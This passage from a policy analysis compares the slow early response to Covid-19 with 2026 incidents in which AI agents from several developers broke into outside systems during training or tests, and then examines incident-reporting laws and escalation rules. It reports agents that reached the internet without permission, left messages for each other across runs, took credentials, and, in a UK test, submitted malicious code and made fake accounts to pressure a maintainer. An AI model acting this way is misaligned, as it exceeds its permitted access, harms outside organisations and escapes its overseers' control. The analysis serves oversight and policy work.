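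Britain's plans were written for influenza, and its 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. A summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government notes that planners had not checked whether the plans could adapt to a different kind of emergency. The underlying study, Martin, Kan and Fink's *Crisis preparation in the age of long emergencies*, adds that the British crisis system was built mainly for short or local events such as floods and terrorist attacks. A plan for the wrong disease can slow a government down, but ministers can drop it. New Zealand also had an influenza plan, and its government abandoned that plan's approach within weeks and set out to eliminate the virus instead.

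Another possibility is that officials understood the warning but had not agreed how to respond. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that none of the four governments had planned for a possible mandatory lockdown. In evidence quoted by UnHerd, Woolhouse said "there were no guidelines for when a lockdown should be implemented", and the former chancellor George Osborne said the Treasury had no reason to plan for one because nobody had thought it possible. Ferguson recalled, in remarks reported by The London Economic, that scientists grew concerned in the week before 13 March about the lack of a resolved plan for social distancing. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts that Johnson's advisers were still sketching a new strategy on whiteboards on the weekend of 14 March.

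Still, the four measures WHO's committee recommended on 30 January did not include a lockdown. Britain could do the recommended testing and tracing only on a small scale, and on 12 March it stopped trying to trace every contact. So Britain lacked capacity, and it also had not decided how many cases would be enough to start building it.

### What the early movers had in common

Countries that moved early received the same alarm from WHO, at the same time, as those that moved late, and faced much the same uncertainty, so the alarm and the uncertainty can't by themselves explain why Taiwan and Britain acted so differently. Taiwan and South Korea had organisations with the authority to act and measures ready to use. Taiwan opened a central command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. South Korea had changed its laws after MERS so that regulators could approve tests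 quickly and contact tracers could use personal data. Martin and colleagues point out that Britain could not have copied this tracing, because its rules on access to personal data were different.

New Zealand locked down on 25 March, two days after Britain announced its lockdown, but at an earlier stage of its outbreak. It had found its first case only on 28 February and had about 200 cases and no deaths, when Britain already had more than 300 deaths. On 21 March, New Zealand's government had published a four-level alert system setting out which restrictions would apply at each level, and it moved to the highest level within days. This suggests a government can agree on its actions quite late, provided the outbreak at home is still small.

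By the end of 2020 Covid-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan, 25 in New Zealand and about 900 in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), the Panel took the low death tolls in countries that acted promptly as evidence that the pandemic was preventable, but controlling the virus in these countries doesn't prove that similar measures everywhere would have stopped it worldwide. All three can also control their borders unusually well, since two are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed. The Panel examined 28 countries, but it chose them for having the best, worst and median death rates, which makes it hard to separate the effects of early action from those of geography.

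The most plausible explanation is that waiting seemed to do little harm and no one had agreed in advance when to stop waiting. These two problems probably reinforced each other. Without an agreed trigger for action, ministers had to decide again each day in February whether to accept definite disruption for an uncertain benefit, and they could always put off the decision until there was more data.

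### Which delay was longest

The action delay was the longest that anyone can date with confidence, at six to nine weeks in Britain. News of the outbreak took six days to reach all governments, and confirmation that the virus spread between people took about three weeks. The detection delay may have been longer than the action delay if the virus first infected someone in October, but for much of that time there were probably too few patients for any doctor to notice a pattern.

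Faster reporting helps only if the report triggers the response, and in Britain it mostly didn't. Ferguson recalled that the modelling had been available for a couple of weeks before Britain changed course in March, and that it became firmer as data came in from British patients. If ministers act only when they see harm at home, a warning that arrives a week earlier doesn't bring the lockdown forward. Taiwan could use an earlier warning because its officials already knew how they would respond.

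A rule that made frontier developers report AI incidents within 24 hours would not by itself ensure early action. An official who receives a prompt report still has to weigh the certain disruption of a shutdown against harm that might not happen, and without an agreed trigger the easiest choice is to ask for more information. The rule would therefore also need to specify who can restrict the model, on what evidence, and how soon. It could make the first restriction temporary and easy to reverse, so that a false alarm does less damage.

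## Were the AI incidents of 2026 detected and reported any faster?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or tests. The break-ins did little lasting harm, but some are dated precisely enough to measure the same three delays as in early 2020. A dash in the table marks a date that is still unclear.

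| Incident | Start | Discovery by the developer | Notice to victim or government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent and Services Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | End of July | – | Mid-September |
| Anthropic's Claude, four incidents | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September |
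| Meta's model | – | – | – | Early August |
| Claude in a British government test | July | – | – | Detailed account in October |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached the open internet on 8 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity in its research systems. The activity came from an evaluation of how well its models could hack, which staff began stopping at 17:37. The next day they found evidence that the agents were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The detection delay was therefore 11 days and the notification delay one day. These dates come from OpenAI's own technical report, though the company also had two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, review the agents' behaviour.

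The attack had been over for six days by 19 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's timeline.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably two to four days after the first compromise on 11 July. The company recognised the intruder as an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company could not yet tell which model was involved, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

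OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack three days later, when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Luck played a part, because OpenAI would presumably have taken longer to suspect its own models without the alert of 19 July, which concerned the agents' unrelated activity against OpenAI's own systems.

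The 11-day figure also makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because staff had seen earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline the same day, repaired the weaknesses they found and told the software's maker on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the open internet again. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board at the time, or understand why communication between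 agents mattered.

The action delay was 22 days if the alert of 27 June counts as a usable warning, and under six hours if only the alert of 19 July does. Britain's action delay in 2020 also depends on which warning is counted as usable. In both cases, people with some power to act had the information weeks before anyone used it.

The June decision also helps to separate two explanations for Britain's delay, the disruption that acting would cause and the lack of an agreed point at which to act. Stopping an internal test is far less disruptive than locking down a country, yet staff still let it run. So the lack of an agreed point probably matters even when acting causes little disruption. Staff may also have misread the signs of hacking, which look normal in a test in which models are asked to hack.

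The response in July fits this reading. Responders dealt quickly with what looked like an ordinary security fault, but missed that agents were cooperating across separate runs, which was new. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. British officials had a similar problem with Covid-19 because their pandemic plan was for influenza.

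Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because other runs would have continued. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The Australian health statistics site

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines for skin conditions gained access to non-public parts of a statistics site run by Services Australia. The agency administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

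The Australian breach went unnoticed for about 55 days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its records of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. That date comes from a timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It could have raised the matter more easily in person, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the Australian deputy prime minister on 1 September and its head of global policy met senior officials on 14 September. Neither seems to have mentioned the breach (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*). They may not have known about it, in which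 case OpenAI had again failed to pass a warning up to its leaders.

The government then added delays of its own:

- Services Australia's security team first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- The team began to validate the report on Monday 14 September, after a weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.
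- Officials and OpenAI held their first technical exchange on 22 September.

The health treaty set a time limit for national governments to report to WHO. The report took three times that long to pass between offices of a single government.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, 97 days after it happened, and called it "obviously unacceptable", as Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* reported. He also objected to the use of a public inbox.

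OpenAI said it had wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The month of waiting did not produce a full account. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Governments also waited for better information in February 2020, but they were deciding whether to disrupt millions of lives, while OpenAI only had to decide whether to send a short, provisional warning.

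OpenAI told one victim within a day and another after a month, possibly because it was under more pressure to disclose the first incident. In July, Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long. In August, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Australian breach. A more innocent explanation is that the search covered billions of runs, and a two-month-old intrusion may have seemed less urgent than one still under investigation. Both probably contributed, but only the first implies that companies will report late when an incident is serious and still secret.

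OpenAI's review went on to identify activity on the sites of three other Australian bodies: the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, the health department of Victoria and the national health and welfare institute. The company said the institute's case did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. On 25 September it disclosed that agents had used US government sites in unexpected ways, although it found no compromise at the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. By October the company had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

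### Google, Anthropic, Meta and the British test

Google's case went unreported the longest after the developer learned of it. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Gemini models hacked three companies in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July but decided it did not need to tell the public. It confirmed the hacks only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in mid-September, about seven weeks after Google learned of them.

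According to Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, an outside security firm, Irregular, had run the test, apparently with a faulty configuration, and Gemini reportedly took no information. That makes the incident close to a pure near miss, the kind of event a company can most easily persuade itself not to publish. Using a contractor also adds a step to reporting, because the tester has to tell the developer before the developer can tell anyone else.

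Anthropic first disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. By 9 September it had reported four, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Smalley and Greig noted at the end of September that Anthropic had not named the affected organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in early August that uktech.news' *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* called "eerily similar".

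The British case is different because a government body ran the test. In July, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The government didn't have to wait for a company to report the incident, but a government that tests dangerous models can evidently cause an incident itself.

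These admissions came close together. OpenAI reviewed its old runs because of what had happened at Hugging Face, and the timing suggests that others did something similar. Doctors in Wuhan also recognised their first reported case only in hindsight. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, several of these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Some incidents may still be hidden. On 23 September, researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, published evidence that OpenAI agents had tried to hack other websites. The activity appeared to run from 6 March until at least 16 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

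### Compared with early 2020

| Delay | Covid-19 | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 to 11 weeks | 11 days | 55 days |
| Notification | 6 days for the outbreak, about 3 weeks for spread between people | 1 day | 29 days |
| Action | 53 days in Britain | Under 6 hours or 22 days, depending on the warning | 4 days |

For Hugging Face, the action delay runs until OpenAI began stopping its evaluations. For Services Australia, it runs from OpenAI's email to 14 September, when work to secure the site was under way.

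Measured in days, detection and reporting were faster in the Hugging Face case than in the first weeks of the pandemic, but not in the Australian case. But the speed of the event matters more than the number of days. Almost all of the pandemic's harm was still to come when WHO heard about Wuhan, whereas OpenAI's agents had already finished by the time it traced them to Hugging Face. If they had been destroying data instead of looking for answers to a test, a notification delay of one day would have made no difference.

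The cases also differ in where the longest delay occurred, which was in acting in Britain and in detection in the Australian case. Notification was the second-longest delay there, and the agency started work within days of receiving the report. A rule requiring faster notification of governments could have saved at most 29 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. The Hugging Face case looks more like Britain in February 2020, because OpenAI had alerts but its staff either judged them unimportant or did not pass on what they meant.

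These figures come from two well-dated incidents at one company, so they can't establish how the industry behaves. Known cases probably make detection look quicker than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. They may also make notification look slower than it is, because a company that warns its victim promptly and privately is less likely to make the news.

None of the summer's incidents clearly reached the level of an AI emergency, and staff might respond much faster if a hospital's systems were failing. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave in the middle of a disaster. They are a fair test of the earlier stage, when a problem still looks minor. Covid-19 also looked minor at first, and the people who read the early reports had to decide what to do before the harm was obvious.

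### What OpenAI changed

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of voluntary rules for disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. The framework came with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Hashim notes that the framework "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain" and that the Australian breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

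OpenAI could have reported the behaviour without identifying the agency, though there was a reasonable argument for holding back the details. Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before, and publicity might have invited others to exploit it. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before the government was ready.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

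Several of the changes address detection. OpenAI cut off live internet access from the research environments involved and expanded its monitoring, including automated checks of the reasoning models write as they work. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and would also have caught the Australian activity. These are the company's own judgements about incidents it has already studied, and new ones may look different. Faster detection may also not be enough, since the run continued after the alert of 27 June reached a person.

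The new escalation protocol is therefore the more promising change. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. The protocol will also specify who can pause or end a run and who decides whether to tell affected parties. OpenAI is also building a system that stops an evaluation automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert within a short time. This automatic stop is close to the agreed trigger that British ministers lacked in February 2020. It would not have applied on 27 June, because staff did answer the alert, so the outcome would have depended on the severity level the rules assigned to the behaviour.

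*What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, in Dynamic Business, lists immediate incident reporting among the changes Kwon outlined. This was the main promise for governments. As with "immediately" in the health treaty, the promise will mean little unless OpenAI defines the moment from which "immediate" is measured. On 12 August its security team had a written record of the breach, but the company still thought it needed to investigate further before telling anyone.

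## Would mandatory incident reporting raise the alarm in time?

OpenAI's promise of immediate reporting is voluntary. California already required developers to report serious incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But state officials said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the reporting deadline never applied.

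### What the rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat to the public is imminent. The 15 days run from discovery, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

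Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Under the law, a catastrophe involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to such a catastrophe, but an escape that does little damage would not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener told Pho that the veto had been a mistake.

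New York (through its RAISE Act) and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which also cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and a Code of Practice that developers can sign sets out how reporting works for general-purpose models. The Act's deadlines, like California's, apply only once an event meets the legal definition, nearly all of which requires harm to have occurred.

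Britain has no comparable rule. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, warned that the government might learn of new kinds of harm from the news. It recommended, among other things, that the government start by reporting failures in its own use of AI. That looks sensible after the British test in which a model attacked a real software project.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for the United States. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, giving a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering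 the incident.

Suppose a developer had claimed that its model could not help someone without security expertise find and exploit software weaknesses. One confirmed case of such help would trigger the duty to report, even if the attack failed. The agency could then coordinate containment, examine the model and require other developers to fix the same problem. Ortega modelled these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and both of OpenAI's best-documented break-ins happened during internal training or testing.

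### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria for raising the alarm work on real cases. They first built their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from rules in health, finance, aviation and cybersecurity. An official works through eight criteria in order:

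1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the copying of a model's parameters out of the developer's systems, or loss of control by the developer? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
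5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels?
6. Does containment require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure affecting other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

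| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; a Russian-linked network that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
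| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI; reported Israeli use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These results come from the team's own framework and don't show what a company would have had to report under European or Californian law. The school shooting case fails the first criterion because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not its cause. Excluding it is awkward, because the alleged failure was that nobody raised an alarm.

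The test also has a more technical weakness. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached the severity threshold once they assessed many small harms together, but they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category on the numerical scale. The decision to escalate therefore depended on judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently. Ten hand-picked cases also can't show how often such rules would miss an incident, so the study is more useful for explaining why they would.

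### Why the alarm would not go off

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons incidents go undetected. The most important for an AI emergency is that most legal duties to report begin only once harm is confirmed. Suppose a developer discovers that thieves have copied a frontier model's parameters. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The thieves would cause that harm from computers the developer cannot see, so the developer might never learn that it had to report the theft. A hospital they attacked would know about the damage, but probably not about the theft.

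The health treaty avoids this problem for the four diseases that states must always report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not the patient recovers or infects anyone else. The third criterion in the framework applies the same principle to AI. Gomez and colleagues would use such automatic triggers where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. They found only one trigger in California's law that does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

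A list of events that must always be reported works best for dangers that people know and can recognise. Covid-19 was a new disease and not on the treaty's list, so officials had to use the four questions that require judgement. A laboratory can confirm whether a patient has smallpox, but engineers might argue for days about whether they have lost control of a model. They could more easily agree that a model's parameters have left a company's servers, or that an agent has entered a computer it had no permission to use, because they can check the logs for both.

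The second cause is that the rules judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one of them might count as a minor or moderate harm, but together they were severe. The EU's rules for banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, require firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision. Many small intrusions by AI agents could also go unreported because none is serious enough on its own.

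The third cause is that it can be hard to tell whether an incident meets a threshold. A European developer may have to decide whether an incident infringed legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which even lawyers may find difficult within a few days. California's thresholds are clear but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall well below them. The banking rules are a useful middle course, with several measurable thresholds, including disruption that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or that lasts more than 24 hours.

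The fourth cause matters more for slow harms. Reporting laws cover events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counted as an incident, OpenAI would always be reporting one. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting an abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. A sudden jump in the rate might also be an early sign of a fast-moving incident, but companies would first need to agree on what to count.

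Whether Australia would have been warned about the breach at Services Australia depends on the criteria used. This framework would have produced a warning, whereas SB 53 would probably have required nothing, because its trigger depends on serious harm. AI caused the breach, and no military exclusion applied. The third criterion is debatable, since the agent went beyond its permitted environment but OpenAI could still stop it, which isn't loss of control on the strict definition. The fourth would link the breach to the Hugging Face incident if both resulted from agents with internet access working around obstacles. The harm was well below severe, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records, and nothing suggests permanent damage. But the breach was a near miss that revealed a failure affecting other systems, so the eighth criterion would produce an alert.

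### What the deadlines would have changed

Suppose instead that every rule had covered the Australian breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, so a reporting period that starts at discovery would have begun by then.

| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| No binding deadline (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
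| SB 53's ordinary 15 days | 27 August | 70 |
| SB 53's 24 hours for an imminent threat | 13 August | 56 |
| Ortega's 24 hours | 13 August | 56 |
| Report at the moment of discovery | 12 August | 55 |

The 15-day rule would have saved two weeks, and either 24-hour rule would have saved four. None of them would have shortened the first 55 days, when the incident had not yet been detected, because their deadlines run from discovery. Even the 24-hour rules would have saved Hugging Face little time, because OpenAI told the company the day after its monitoring raised the alert.

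Fifteen days is also far too long for an emergency. If harm doubled every six hours, as in the earlier illustration, there would be time for 60 doublings, and the incident would have harmed everyone it could long before the report was due. SB 53's 24-hour deadline is meant for such cases, but it requires the developer to recognise that the threat is imminent. In July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agent was attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face knew that it was under attack but not whose agent was responsible.

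If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company can benefit from not looking for escapes. If two developers had the same number of escapes, the one with better monitoring would find more of them, file more reports and look more dangerous. A law could reduce the advantage of poor monitoring by setting minimum standards for it, or by counting the deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed the escape. Inspectors would then need access to the logs, because a company can't report an escape it missed.

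SB 53 does little of this. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. That summary might reveal weak monitoring, but it would not reveal an agent that had just escaped. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

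Reporting can still help developers detect other incidents sooner. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. If developers had to share near misses, a report on one escape could prompt the same search at every other company within days. Ortega also suggests that customers and companies that build on a model may need a way to report incidents. Victims should have one too, since Hugging Face noticed its intruder several days before OpenAI did.

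### Reasons to stay silent

Developers usually see a danger first and have the least reason to report it, a problem Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". Affected states were in the same position under the health treaty.

A developer's most concrete reason to stay silent is legal. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then issued a subpoena. Bonta sued in November, and the state now says that poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) also describes the case as one about missing safeguards.

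The suit therefore concerns the attack, not the reporting of it. But it could still make lawyers at other companies wary of recording or disclosing near misses. Earlier near misses make a later accident easier to foresee, so every internal record of one is potential evidence. A cautious lawyer would advise against the kind of disclosure in OpenAI's technical report, which described the warnings its staff had received in May and June. Silence would hardly have spared OpenAI an investigation, though, because Hugging Face had already gone public.

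Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage early reporting. An early report invites bad publicity, but Google got bad publicity anyway when the press revealed its models' break-ins, and Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for the delay as well as the breach. A company that expects an incident to become public has good reason to report it first, but one that thinks exposure is unlikely may prefer to wait.

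Support for stricter laws doesn't guarantee prompt reports either. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. When the article appeared on 24 August, OpenAI's security team had known about the Australian breach for at least 12 days, and Services Australia did not hear of it for another 17. The people at OpenAI who asked for the stronger law may well have known nothing about the breach.

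Employees have their own reasons to be cautious about reporting. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say exactly what the three had done.

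The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside group OpenAI brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

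The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while doing useful safety work. But other employees don't know the facts either, and they still have to decide what to do. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because someone who notices a worrying log entry may not know whether reporting it would break a confidentiality rule.

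### Making reports safer to send

Aviation deals with fear of blame by separating investigation from punishment. International rules require investigators to examine serious near misses in order to prevent accidents, without assigning fault. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reports. A no-blame rule for AI would probably bring in more reports, but complete immunity would let a careless developer protect itself by reporting what it did. A narrower rule could stop prosecutors from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts from other evidence, so Bonta's suit could still go ahead.

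Keeping reports confidential reduces the harm that reporting does to a company's reputation. California exempts incident reports from its public-records laws, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual, anonymised summary. But confidentiality also delays the warning to everyone else, much as the health treaty restricted what WHO could share after a state had notified it. A yearly summary is useful for studying trends, but in an emergency the office would need to send the technical details to other developers and likely victims the same day, with the company's name removed if necessary.

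Whistleblower protection covers cases where managers decide not to report. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose serious dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR doesn't obviously qualify, which is a serious gap because the law depends on tips for enforcement.

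Broader triggers and safer channels would also produce more reports, and officials could miss the important ones. Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents in news reports since 2014, an average of about three a day, which a small office could handle. There could be far more reports from inside companies, since OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of runs. Under Ortega's definition, a developer might have to report every trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, if each one weakens a claim in the national security case.

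Much of this burden depends on how officials count incidents. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed were one attack and would need one report. If companies group incidents by cause, as European banks must, they can file fewer reports and still show the pattern. California still has to decide how to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state could ask for a few lines within 24 hours of any unauthorised access to an outside system, and for the full explanation later. Such a notice would be quick to read, and it would remove OpenAI's reason for waiting in August, which was that it did not yet have a full account.

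## Why did basic facts stay in dispute, and who would establish them in an AI emergency?

A government could learn of an AI incident from a brief notice within 24 hours, but the facts in it would come from the developer. During the pandemic, governments also relied on accounts they couldn't check. Some facts stayed in dispute because someone withheld them, some because nobody knew them yet, and some because experts resisted the evidence. A power to demand records helps only when someone is withholding facts that the records contain.

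### The genome

The clearest case of withholding is the virus's genetic sequence, which laboratories needed to build a test. AP's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reconstructed the delay from interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. A private company had pieced together most of the genome by 27 December 2019. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded all of it by 2 January, and three more laboratories had by 5 January.

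None of them published it, because China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai posted the sequence anyway, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day.

AP blamed the delay on tight control of information and competition within the Chinese health system. Officials said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it consistently. Checking was reasonable, since a wrong sequence could have led to faulty tests abroad, but four laboratories had finished by 5 January, so it needn't have taken another six days.

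In Thailand, scientists found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. WHO published a first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the sequence's release. The outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At a steady rate, it would have grown about fivefold in the nine days between the Wuhan institute's result and the sequence's release. Earlier release would have prevented only some of that growth, because testing alone doesn't isolate infected people.

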